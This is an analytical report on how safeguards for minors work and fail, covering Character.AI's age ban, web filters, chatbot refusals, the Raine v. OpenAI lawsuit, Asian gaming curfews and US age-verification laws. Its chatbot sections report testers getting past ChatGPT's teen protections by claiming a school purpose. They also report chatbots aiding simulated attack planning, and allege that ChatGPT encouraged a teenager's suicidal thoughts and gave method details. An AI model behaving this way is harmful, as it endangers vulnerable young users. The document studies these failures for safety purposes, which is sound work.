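Minors kept access to the rest of the service. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that they could still create images and read their old chats. The company also launched "Stories", guided interactive fiction with the same characters.

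Character.AI used to rely on users to state their own age, according to a guide for families on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. To enforce its ban on minors, the company now estimates age with a model that uses the kinds of characters a user chooses to chat with, other activity on the site and data from third parties. A user flagged as a minor who says they are an adult can take a selfie check with Persona, which asks for an ID only if the selfie fails.

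Relying on choice of character to guess age is risky. The model will probably classify a 15-year-old who chats with characters from a school drama as young, but it may classify one who seeks out romantic characters popular with adults as older. The ban was arguably meant most of all for teenagers in the second group. Character.AI has not said how much weight it gives this signal, and the other data may compensate.

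The checks did not reach everyone at once. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on the day of the deadline that age verification was available only in the United States, with no date for other countries. Some wrongly flagged adults could not submit an ID and had to write to customer support. Others never saw a check, probably because the company already considered them adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the service, describes the service's enforcement as weak and reports that young people still get in. It calls the evidence for this anecdotal, and part of that evidence is how many young people share their characters and funny conversations on TikTok. Stories and old chats could be the source of some of these posts, so they are a poor measure of how many minors still have open-ended chat.

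### Losing a companion, and looking for another

KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that, before the ban took effect, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that sudden withdrawal could put some young users at risk of self-harm and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. The company responded that it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, reduced the daily hours in advance and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. The ban took effect four weeks after it was announced.

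*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) gives the fullest account of how young people experience such restrictions. The researchers collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keywords and a language model to find those that teenagers had probably written about relationships with chatbots. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software first grouped the quotations by topic, and two of the researchers then reviewed the results.

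Some of the users said an age restriction had taken away something that supported them. One had used an app to manage their mental health but lost access because they were a minor. Others said that teenagers mostly wanted comfort, creativity or help through a bad time, and that rules aimed at sexual content had taken these away too. They did not object to protection itself, and one suggested sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, which is closer to OpenAI's approach than to Character.AI's.

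The same study gives reasons for restricting these services. Users wrote of giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and one had a panic attack on finding a site unavailable. Some described characters that continued making sexual advances after being told the user was under age. A child this dependent on a chatbot may have the most to gain from stopping but find it hardest to stop suddenly. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companies give users technical and emotional support for leaving.

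An age check can also drive people away before it has classified them correctly. After a platform put one user in a restricted mode and asked for a face scan, they stopped using it because they feared being hacked or identified. The safeguard kept this user off the platform, whether they were a minor or an adult.

The study can't show how common any of these reactions is. The researchers inferred age from the text and could not verify it, and their keywords favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse. Teenagers who didn't mind and easily found something else to do would have had little reason to post. The posts also concern several services, so not every complaint is about Character.AI's ban.

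It does contain signs of displacement. One user copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters, and another used AI coding tools to build a replacement platform because they found waiting for access unbearable. But one user said that a character recreated on another service would not feel like the same companion. Attachment to a particular character may therefore make some users try harder to regain access and find rival services less attractive.

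*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), another study of Reddit posts about Character.AI, found users discussing moves to other platforms, as well as tools the community had built to help people migrate. It did not separate minors from adults, who had their own reasons to leave. Neither study counts how many of the roughly two million affected users moved to another chatbot, or compares the protections there.

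## Content filters and chatbot refusals

A teenager who gets past an age check may still face a safeguard that blocks requests based on their content, regardless of who makes them. Web filters have worked this way in homes and schools since the 1990s, and chatbots do something similar when they refuse to answer. A false birth date does not turn these safeguards off, although some services apply a stricter version to accounts they classify as belonging to teenagers.

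### How web filters work

A web filter compares each request with a blocklist, a database of sites that people or software have sorted into categories such as pornography and gambling. If the site belongs to a category that a parent or school has blocked, the user sees a warning page instead. A blocklist misses sites that aren't on it yet, so many filters add a classifier, a model that estimates from a page's words, images or links whether it belongs in a blocked category.

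Filters can inspect different amounts of content depending on where they run. A broadband provider's filter covers every device on the home network, but most web traffic is encrypted, so the provider usually sees only the name of the site. The provider can therefore block a whole video service but not one video. Software on a school laptop can inspect the page itself. Neither covers a teenager's own phone on a mobile network, though mobile operators run filters too.

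All filters let some bad pages through (underblocking) and block some harmless ones (overblocking). Suppose a filter blocks 95% of pornographic pages and 2% of harmless ones. If a teenager tried to open ten pornographic pages and 990 harmless ones, it would block nine or ten pornographic pages and about 20 harmless ones. Overblocking matters most for young people who have nobody to ask offline, such as LGBT teenagers looking for information about health or relationships.

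### Did filters protect teenagers?

Two studies from the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether teenagers in filtered homes had fewer bad experiences online. The earlier one, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Przybylski and Nash, 2017), used 2015 interviews with 515 British 12- to 15-year-olds and their parents. Of the parents, 115 said they used their broadband provider's filter, 277 said they did not, and 123 didn't know. About one teenager in seven reported at least one of seven unpleasant experiences in the previous year, and those in filtered homes were no less likely to report any of them.

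The test was hard for filters to pass. A web filter can do little to prevent several of the seven experiences, such as impersonation and being cheated out of money. Only 2% of the teenagers, about ten people, had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable, too few for a useful comparison. Przybylski and Nash also expected filters to work less well for the 9.6% who said they knew how to remove them, and found no sign of this. But that group had only 49 members, and probably fewer than 20 lived in filtered homes.

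The second study used survey questions that were directly about sexual material. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash analysed a 2010 survey of 11- to 16-year-olds in 25 European countries, with usable answers from 13,176 pairs of parent and child. After registering their hypotheses and analysis, they then surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents. The table shows the share of young people who had seen each kind of material, in the past year for the European survey and the past six months for the British one.

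| Material seen | Europe, no filter | Europe, filter | Britain, no filter | Britain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17% | 12% | 36% | 32% |
| People having sex | 13% | 9% | 20% | 23% |
| Violent sex | 4% | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Any sexual material | 23% | 16% | 39% | 39% |

Przybylski and Nash converted the European differences into the number of households that would have to use a filter to keep one more child from seeing the material. The number was 15 for sexual material of any kind, 17 for nudity and 77 for violent sex. They borrowed the measure from medicine and considered a filter worthwhile if the number was below ten.

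Even the small European benefit is probably overstated, because the comparison did not adjust for age. Younger children were more likely to have filters and less likely to have seen sexual material. Parents used filters for 29% of 11-year-olds and 15% of 16-year-olds, and the shares who had seen sexual material were 7.5% and 35.4%. If the six age groups were equally large, age alone would produce a gap of about three percentage points between children with and without filters, nearly half of the seven-point gap the survey found.

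The British survey covered an age range of only two years, which removes most of this problem. It found no difference for sexual material overall. With a sample of that size, the true difference could be roughly six points in either direction. That range excludes the ten-point reduction the researchers would have considered worthwhile, but not a small benefit.

Filters probably did not cause the doubled rate of violent pornography in filtered homes. Some parents may have turned on a filter after finding out what their child had been watching. If so, their decisions would also hide some of the benefit of filters, so Przybylski and Nash go too far in calling filters "entirely ineffective". They acknowledge that only an experiment could settle the question, and call for one that assigns filters to families at random.

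Both surveys also asked what young people had seen anywhere, including on a friend's phone. A filter could block nearly every pornographic site at home and still make little difference to this total exposure, which is what matters to parents who want to know whether a filter will keep their child from seeing pornography. The findings may not apply to a seven-year-old who might open a bad page by accident, because neither study included children that young.

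These surveys are now eight to sixteen years old. In BMG's survey, children came across most of the harmful content they saw while scrolling. A network filter that detects only the name of the service cannot remove individual posts from a feed.

### How a chatbot declines

A web filter either shows a page or blocks it, but a chatbot writes its own answer, so it can respond in more ways. It can refuse outright, answer only the safe part of a question, add a warning, ask what is going on, or suggest someone to talk to.

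Chatbot refusals come mostly from training. The developer writes rules for the model, produces example conversations, and rewards answers that follow the rules. The model learns a tendency to refuse certain kinds of request rather than checking each one against a list. This tendency usually extends to wordings that nobody anticipated, but it can fail when a user rephrases a request.

Many companies add a separate classifier that scores the user's message, the chatbot's answer, or both. The company decides what a high score triggers, such as a block, a switch to a more cautious model, a message about where to find help, or a review by staff. Some companies keep their strictest classifiers for requests that could lead to catastrophic misuse.

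In ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI supplements these layers with extra protections on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and graphic or sexual content. ChatGPT also should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings. A web filter has no equivalent of these limits on how the chatbot relates to the user, because a reply can break them without containing a forbidden word.

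Under some of the teen rules, ChatGPT redirects the user instead of refusing. If a teenager seems to be trying to avoid doing the work for an assignment, it suggests Study Mode, which goes through the problem step by step. This helps students who are stuck, though those who only want the answer may still look elsewhere.

### Adults posing as teenagers

Several groups have tested these rules by pretending to be children. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about risky behaviour (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT usually warned them first, but gave detailed answers once they said the information was for school.

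In November 2025, testers from the Family Online Safety Institute judged ChatGPT's account protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content". Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) quotes this assessment but gives no failure rate. It also describes a test in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks, and ChatGPT offered help 61% of the time.

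These tests all came before ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media has since tested that version with 4,000 prompts, according to Fowler's article, which called the chatbot unsafe.

The researchers chose requests that a chatbot should refuse, so the 61% doesn't measure how often teenagers' conversations go wrong. To measure the effect of the teen rules, testers would need to send the same prompts from an adult account. The rules made no difference if that account also got help 61% of the time, but if it got help 90% of the time, they prevented about a third of the harmful answers.

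OpenAI now includes evaluations for under-18s in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The evaluations cover difficult cases in areas such as eating disorders, violence and age-restricted goods. Such tests can be much larger than outside ones and easier to repeat with each new model. But testing only the model would miss cases where a teenager's account never received the teen rules.

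Success is also hard to define. According to *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), many child-safety tests count any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. Its example is a test for classrooms that might flag a question about what happens to someone who drinks too much at a party. A teenager who asks this may be about to go to the party or worried about a friend who is already there. The paper also found that prompts written to imitate children often read like an adult's.

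### Why intent is hard to judge

Like a self-declared age, a stated purpose is easy to give, and the chatbot cannot check it. A student writing an essay about eating disorders and a student who has an eating disorder can send the same words, including "for school". A chatbot that accepts this explanation will answer both students, but rejecting it would fail the one writing the essay.

If a chatbot refuses a plain question but answers it when the user adds an excuse, young people will learn to add the excuse. Their messages then reveal less about them, because a teenager who might have said "I'm asking because I feel awful" has found that the chatbot refuses honest questions.

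A chatbot can avoid part of this problem by judging what its answer could be used for instead of guessing who is asking. If a user asks for help with an essay on eating disorders, the chatbot can explain causes, effects and treatments and leave out advice on hiding a disorder from parents, which the essay doesn't need. That answer helps an honest student and gives little to someone using the essay as a pretext. This works less well when the honest user needs the dangerous fact, as when someone asks whether a friend has taken too much of a medicine.

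Long conversations also make intent harder to judge because the evidence is spread across many messages. A young person might mention a bad mark in one message and a week without sleep in another, then ask a factual question that would be unremarkable from anyone else. A classifier that scores each message separately may flag none of them. Scoring the whole history would catch more, but the company would have to keep analysing a young person's most private conversations, and one dark joke could affect the chatbot's replies for months.

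The model itself can also become less reliable over a long conversation. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, so a long exchange in one tone makes the next reply more likely to keep that tone. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards weaken as conversations grow longer. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

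Heavy users would be at greater risk even if the safeguards did not weaken. Suppose one reply in 1,000 breaks the rules. A teenager who asks one question a week would get such a reply about once every 19 years, while a teenager who sends 50 messages a day would get one about every three weeks. Young people who rely on a chatbot for company are therefore the most likely to see it fail, and a test that uses single questions will underestimate their risk.

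### Raine v. OpenAI

A California lawsuit raises the question of who is responsible when a teenager gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with it. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and drew him away from his family.

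The claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed in October 2025, OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. The complaint alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with instructions to let users who raised the subject feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. The family says the company made these changes to keep people using the product.

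Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the amended complaint changed the allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. OpenAI's rules can show what changed and when, but motive will be harder to prove, because a company might also stop refusing if it believes that refusals leave people to face distress alone.

The family also argues that OpenAI could have intervened. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm but never ended the conversation (Fortune, 2025). The suit also says that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block these exchanges (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). This is good evidence that blocking was technically possible, but weaker evidence that it was the right design, because cutting off a person in crisis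 could harm them, whereas withholding song lyrics harms no one. The remedies the parents seek include age verification, parental consent and controls, and automatically ending conversations about self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that Adam had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the family had quoted selectively from his chats, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

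In a court filing quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*, OpenAI also argued that any harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. International Business Times UK's *Adam Raine* reported that the company's terms required under-18s to have a parent's permission and forbade users to bypass its protections. OpenAI contended that he had deliberately worked around the safety filters and disguised his intentions, according to The Decoder. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

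The safeguard existed to protect Adam himself, and the misuse argument would be natural only if it existed to protect other people from him. A young person in crisis may well hide it, so a safeguard that works only when such a user is candid and follows the terms of service does not protect many of the people who need it most.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that courts hearing product cases about software increasingly look at particular features and ask about warnings, safeguards, alternative designs and whether the company could have foreseen the misuse. OpenAI will find it hard to argue that circumvention was unforeseeable, because it said when announcing parental controls that people who try to bypass guardrails can succeed. To hold the company liable, the family must still show that a defect in ChatGPT contributed to the death, and a California jury can divide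 responsibility between the parties.

No jury has considered this yet. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, joined the case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. On 4 August a new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

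Only two of the eight cases in the original request involve minors, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) points out. Early rulings may therefore concern what OpenAI owes all its users more than any special duty to teenagers. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more suits in the same court, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI that same week, and that many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

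### Is refusal the right response?

The Raines' complaint treats the old refusal rule as a protection that OpenAI removed. Many people who work with vulnerable children are less sure that a refusal protects anyone. Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 of them in July and August 2025, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios based on documented harms to children, such as abuse, bullying, eating disorders and isolation, and collected real chatbot replies to each. Each participant saw two or three scenarios, each with two replies side by side, and judged whether each reply would leave the child better or worse off.

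Participants criticised flat refusals as dismissive. One worried about a child who has always heard that there is nobody to rely on, finally asks for help, and gets none. The refusal would confirm what the child already believed and might discourage them from asking anyone else. Another called it irresponsible to leave a child without follow-up or a connection to other support.

Answering a request outright could be worse than refusing it. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and one chatbot suggested gifts without mentioning the age difference. In another, a young person mentioned failing a test and then asked for information that could be dangerous to someone in crisis, and a chatbot supplied it. A filter that looks for forbidden content might miss either request, because the danger lay in the combination of details.

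Participants preferred replies that acknowledged the child's feelings, named the risk in plain words, asked a question or two before giving advice, and directed the child to a person who could help. Details mattered a great deal:

- Advice to talk to a parent can backfire if the parent is the source of the problem.
- A girl who thinks she is in a happy relationship probably won't call a hotline with "sexual assault" in its name.
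- A warning that school staff must report abuse is accurate, but may frighten a child out of telling them.
- Younger children may stop reading after the first paragraph, so the most useful contact should come first.

They also disagreed with one another. Some wanted chatbots to recommend nearby clinics and support groups, while others worried about a child telling a company where they live. To avoid a similar problem with age, one suggested that the chatbot list what is available at each age instead of asking how old the child is. Several wanted the chatbot to remind users that it is not a person, and one said its role has to end at some point, or a child who believes it is human won't look for real therapy.

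The study covers how professionals judge single replies but not what children do after reading them. Cha and colleagues chose pairs of replies that differed in length, refusal and advice to seek help, so the interviews cannot show how often chatbots respond badly. Five of the six authors had ties to Microsoft, which has a chatbot and a commercial reason to prefer conversation to refusal. But the participants did not work for Microsoft, and many wanted chatbots to do less.

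Cha and colleagues also left out young people who deliberately try to break the rules. A chatbot can't exclude them, because it often can't distinguish a child asking for help from one disguising a dangerous request, and the same child may do both in one evening. The kind of reply participants preferred is a reasonable response to either, provided it withholds the dangerous detail, because it still gives some help to a child who wants it.

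This also narrows the gap between the practitioners and the Raines. A chatbot can refuse to give information about methods and still keep talking. The complaint's most serious allegations are that ChatGPT gave that information and discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, and practitioners would object to both. They also wouldn't be satisfied with a count of how often a chatbot mentioned a helpline. If ChatGPT pointed to help more than 100 times over several months, the early suggestions had not been enough, and repeating them was unlikely to work. A person in the same position would have tried to bring in someone else. Since September 2025, OpenAI has been able to alert a parent in some high-risk cases, but only if the teenager's account is linked to the parent's.

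## Designs that add friction

Face checks, age prediction and content filters all depend on recognising a minor or a forbidden request. Other safeguards, such as gaming curfews, a day's wait before an account opens and regional blocks, work by making access inconvenient. Anyone willing to take the trouble can still get through, so these safeguards work only if enough people decide not to bother.

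### Who decides to bother

In the simplest model, a person tries a bypass when its benefit to them exceeds the effort plus the penalty they expect:

benefit > effort + (chance of getting caught × loss if caught)

The right-hand side is the effort of the bypass plus the expected loss. If a child counts the effort as a loss of 3 points, and she has a 10% chance of losing an account worth 10 points to her, the total is 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 points.

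Friction deters casually curious children far more than determined ones. Suppose the benefit of getting in is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across a group of children, and each child tries a bypass only if the benefit exceeds the effort, measured on the same scale. If a bypass takes 1 unit of effort, 90% will try it. If a stricter check raises the effort to 4, only 60% will. The children who drop out are those with the least to gain, so the average benefit among those still trying rises from 5.5 to 7.

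Added friction is also easy to undo. If a friend shares a shortcut that brings the effort of bypassing the check back down to 1, 90% of the children will bypass it again, while everyone who obeys the rules still puts up with the stricter version. If only half of the children hear of the shortcut, 75% will bypass the check.

Children may also be able to use another site. Suppose a rival site has no check and offers 60% of the benefit for no effort. A child will then bypass the check only if the benefit of doing so, minus the effort, is more than the rival offers.

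| | Cost of 1 | Cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival: bypass the check | 90% | 60% |
| No rival: give up | 10% | 40% |
| With rival: bypass the check | 75% | 0% |
| With rival: use the rival | 25% | 100% |

With a rival available, the stricter check ends circumvention completely and keeps nobody away from the material.

Real children differ in how hard they find a check to bypass. One that stops most 11-year-olds may take a 16-year-old a minute to get around. According to Lueks and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines treat an age check that minors can easily bypass as ineffective, and platforms have to judge this by the abilities of the age group concerned. Lueks and colleagues also warn that people have an incentive to circumvent a check they do not accept. For some of the young Australians who laughed about fooling face scans, the effort was part of the fun.

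### China's gaming limits

In November 2019 China barred under-18s from playing online games between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. and limited them to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. In September 2021 it tightened the rules, allowing them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players register with an official ID, and games log minors out when their time is up. A child who can borrow an adult's ID can keep playing, so for many children the ban only makes playing harder.

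The largest study, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), found no sign that the 2019 limits reduced heavy gaming. It used records from Unity, which makes software for building games and tracking play. The records covered seven billion hours of play in China in the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the limits began. The researchers classed a player profile as heavy in any week when it logged more than four hours of play a day on six days. The share of heavy profiles rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, a 14% increase in the odds. Heavy play rose by more than that in Russia, Poland and Sweden over the same weeks, so the limits probably did not cause the rise in China.

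However, these data could hardly have revealed a success. Unity's records contain no ages, and most players are adults. Zendle and colleagues cite a report by the Chinese gaming company Tencent that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy profiles in Unity's data, and every one of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, which is less than it ordinarily varied from week to week. The researchers had also decided in advance that only a doubling of the odds would count as a meaningful change, and a rule for minors could not have come close to the equivalent reduction, a halving. Tencent's figure dates from after the limits began, so minors' share may have been higher beforehand, but it would have to have been several times higher to change this conclusion.

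Zendle and colleagues also followed 10,000 individual profiles and found that their odds of heavy play were 25% higher under the limits, after allowing for a general decline over time. But they included only profiles that played in all 22 weeks, which excluded any child who had stopped playing. Unity's records also come mainly from smaller companies' games. Enforcement may have been weakest in those games, and heavy players may have switched to them from big companies' games.

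The researchers repeated the before-and-after comparison for the 2021 rule and again found an increase, from 1.29 to 1.51 hours of average weekly playtime per profile. This comparison has the same weaknesses. A survey that records age is better suited to the question.

In *Restricting Video Games in China*, Wang (2026) used one such survey, the China Family Panel Studies, to compare 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the rule covered, with 18- and 19-year-olds, whom it did not, before and after the rule took effect. In a working version of the paper, Wang estimated that minors' daily internet use fell by 42 to 56 minutes relative to the older group, from an average of 259 minutes. Among high-school students, the share who played games fell by 10 to 11 percentage points from 58%. In the full sample, which included young people who had left school, the change in the share who played was too small to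 distinguish from chance.

The estimated 56-minute fall in internet use looks high. Wang calculates that a typical high-school student who cut their play from the old pattern to the new legal limit would have played about 48 minutes less a day. A 56-minute fall would therefore require everyone to obey and nobody to fill the time with anything else online. The survey had fewer than a thousand high-school-age respondents in each round and relied on their own reports. Something else may also have affected the two age groups differently during the pandemic. The direction of the estimate is probably right, and the published version describes compliance as "substantial but incomplete".

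Children's answers about the 2021 rule fit the cost model fairly well. In *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024), teachers gave their pupils a questionnaire three months after the rule began. The researchers analysed the answers of 430 pupils who had previously played for at least two hours a day. About 15% admitted to breaking the rule. Using a relative's identity, which takes little effort or money, was much more common (14%) than renting someone else's account (3%), which costs money and is illegal. Those who broke the rule had played for an average of 265 minutes a day beforehand, compared with about 200 for the rest. Rural children, whose parents tend to supervise internet use less, were about twice as likely to break it as urban children (21% against 11%).

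Pupils who answered a questionnaire sent through their teacher had good reason to hide a violation. Wang cites reports from parents and students that about a third of minors used a parent's account.

Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, criticised Zhou and colleagues for leaving out the 2019 limits, which were already in force when the 2021 rule was introduced. The omission matters because all 430 pupils said they had been playing online games for two hours or more a day, which was over the 2019 weekday limit. If their answers are accurate, the 2019 rule had not restrained any of them, but the 2021 rule restrained most. This is probably because companies had begun using face recognition at login and during play, which made borrowed IDs harder to use.

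The same team replied with results for 2,715 children with an average age of about 11. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that 93.6% reported complying and that average gaming time fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the rule allows only three in a week without a holiday. The researchers note that some of the time may have gone on offline games, which the rule does not cover. If it didn't, many of the children who said they complied can't have done so.

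Much of the time that children no longer spent gaming went to other screens. Of the 430 heavy gamers, 59% said they watched short videos when they could not play, 23% played games that had no limits and 36% played sports. Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming* found a similar shift in the market for iPhone apps, where use of games fell and use of social media and e-books rose. That study relied on a data company's estimates of downloads and revenue and could not separate minors from adults. Wang's survey study looked for the benefits the government had hoped for. It found no detectable short-run improvement in academic performance, no clear increase in study time and some hints of lower mental well-being. These results suggest that a restriction can change how young people spend their time without making them better off.

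### South Korea's midnight curfew

South Korea tried a much narrower limit. From November 2011, companies could not offer online games to under-16s between midnight and 6 a.m. A month later, a panel commissioned by a gaming website called the effect "nominal" because young players were finding workarounds, according to TechSpot's *Korea bans kids from late night gaming, they don't listen*.

Better evidence supports a similar conclusion. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey of about 244,000 adolescents between 2011 and 2015 to compare changes among those aged 15 or under with changes among those aged 16 or over. In 2012 the younger group's daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes relative to the older group's. The difference was 3.2 minutes in 2013 and indistinguishable from zero by 2014. The researchers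 found no effect on internet addiction or hours of sleep.

An average over all adolescents can hide a large effect on a few. If only 6% of the younger group had been gaming after midnight, and each of them had played an hour less, the average would also have fallen by 3.6 minutes. The survey measured total internet use, so it cannot show how many children stopped playing at night or how many kept playing under a parent's identity. Even if the curfew worked for some, the survey shows that the effect faded within about two years. The model predicts this when workarounds spread, although older teenagers' habits may also have changed in that time for other reasons.

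In November 2021, two months after China tightened its own limits, South Korea's parliament voted to repeal the curfew. The repeal took effect on 1 January 2022, according to ungovr's *South Korea*, an online guide to the country's internet laws. The country kept a system in which families choose the hours a child can play.

### American pornography laws

Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023, and another 24 states have since passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked everyone in most of these states, including adults. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open. Residents could therefore visit a site that had not complied, use a VPN to appear to be in another state, or stop watching pornography.

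Researchers first measured the response through Google searches. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened in a state without its law from a weighted mix of states that had no such law and closely matched its past searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that had complied were 51% lower than this estimate, while searches for a large site that had not complied were 48.1% higher and searches for VPN services were 23.6% higher. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, found a larger immediate jump in VPN searches. They rose 47% in the week a law took effect, and the rise lasted about 20 weeks.

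These percentages can't be added or subtracted, because each has a different base. If the site that complied began with 1,000 searches a day and the other with 500, the first would have lost 510 and the second gained only about 240. Google also places people by their internet address, so someone who searches for Pornhub through a VPN is counted in another state, which makes the drop in their own state look larger than it is. A search for a VPN shows interest, but not whether the person installed one or what they used it for.

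Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided most of these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. The panel's software logs the sites each device visits even when a VPN is on, and places the device by its owner's registered location. Brown and colleagues compared changes in browsing after Pornhub closed in a state with changes in states where it was still open. Of every 100 hours that panel members had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites:

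- 50 had been on sites that never restricted access
- 30 continued on the restricted sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs
- 10 moved from restricted to unrestricted sites
- 10 stopped

Obstacles affected only half of the hours. Of those, about three-fifths continued through a VPN, a fifth moved elsewhere and a fifth stopped. The researchers saw little movement to obscure sites outside the top 25.

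This gives a rough value, for adults, of one of the two quantities that determine whether a stricter gate increases total harm. Half the hours that left the restricted sites moved to sites that had not complied, so total harm would rise only if an hour on those sites did more than twice as much harm as an hour on the restricted ones. The study did not measure how harmful either kind of site is.

It also did not include anyone under 18, the group the laws were meant to protect. The indirect evidence about minors is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and teenagers may behave like them. But time on adult sites fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without, possibly because children had been visiting the sites on the family computer and stopped. The panel also missed private browsing, which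 many people probably use to visit such sites.

Measuring total hours gives most of the weight to heavy users. Among devices that had visited any adult site, the most active third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the least active third 0.13 minutes, or about eight seconds. If every device in the least active third had stopped visiting these sites, total time would barely have changed. A law could therefore prevent a lot of accidental or casual visits, which may be what matters most for a 12-year-old, and still seem to do little in this study.

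Pornhub's decision also makes these laws an unusual test of age checks, because in most of the affected states an adult willing to show a passport could not do so and had to use a VPN to see the site. Fewer adults would need a VPN where sites offer a real check, so the 30 hours don't show what share of people would evade such a check.

### Defaults, quiet hours, waits and repeat checks

Milder friction leaves more of the choice to the user. One example is a protective default, a setting such as a private profile that a service turns on for young people but lets them change. Turning it off may take only a few taps, but users will leave it on as long as it bothers them less than those taps would. Defaults therefore work best for protections that teenagers don't mind having. A private profile hardly limits someone who only wants to talk to friends, but it greatly limits someone who wants an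 audience.

A company's figure for how many teenagers keep a default on can mislead. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use a service, but 300 of them registered as adults, so they never received the default. If 630 of the other 700 keep it on, the company can accurately report that 90% of its teenage accounts keep the default on, but only 63% of the teenagers have the protection. If changing the setting requires a parent's approval, the 90% also partly reflects how hard the setting is to change. To find out what the default achieves, the company could turn it on for a randomly chosen half of new teenage accounts and compare the outcomes for the two halves, including how many teenagers leave or open a second account.

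Quiet hours, which mute notifications or close an app at night, are a gentler form of South Korea's curfew. If a teenager can dismiss them, they won't stop her from staying up once she has decided to, but they may help if she would have slept had her phone not buzzed. Unlike a closure she can't dismiss, they also give her no reason to borrow her mother's account.

A waiting period works when a child's desire for access fades quickly. Suppose she rates the effort of a bypass at 4 points and the value of access at 6 points tonight but only 3 tomorrow. She would go ahead tonight, but after a one-day wait the bypass would no longer be worth the effort. A child whose whole class is in a group chat will want to join just as much the next day, so the wait only annoys her. The wait also has to be long enough for interest to fade. Some Australian platforms blocked self-declared under-16s for only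 a few hours, which was probably too short.

Repeated checks make it harder for young people to keep their access. If bypassing a check takes 1 unit of effort, doing it four times a year takes 4, and in the earlier example this would cut the share who bypass from 90% to 60%. But bypassing usually gets easier with practice. If each attempt after the first takes only 0.2 units, the total is 1.6 and 84% would still do it. Repetition therefore helps most against workarounds that need another person each time, such as using an older brother's face, and least against a saved VPN setting. It also requires honest adults to take the check four times a year.

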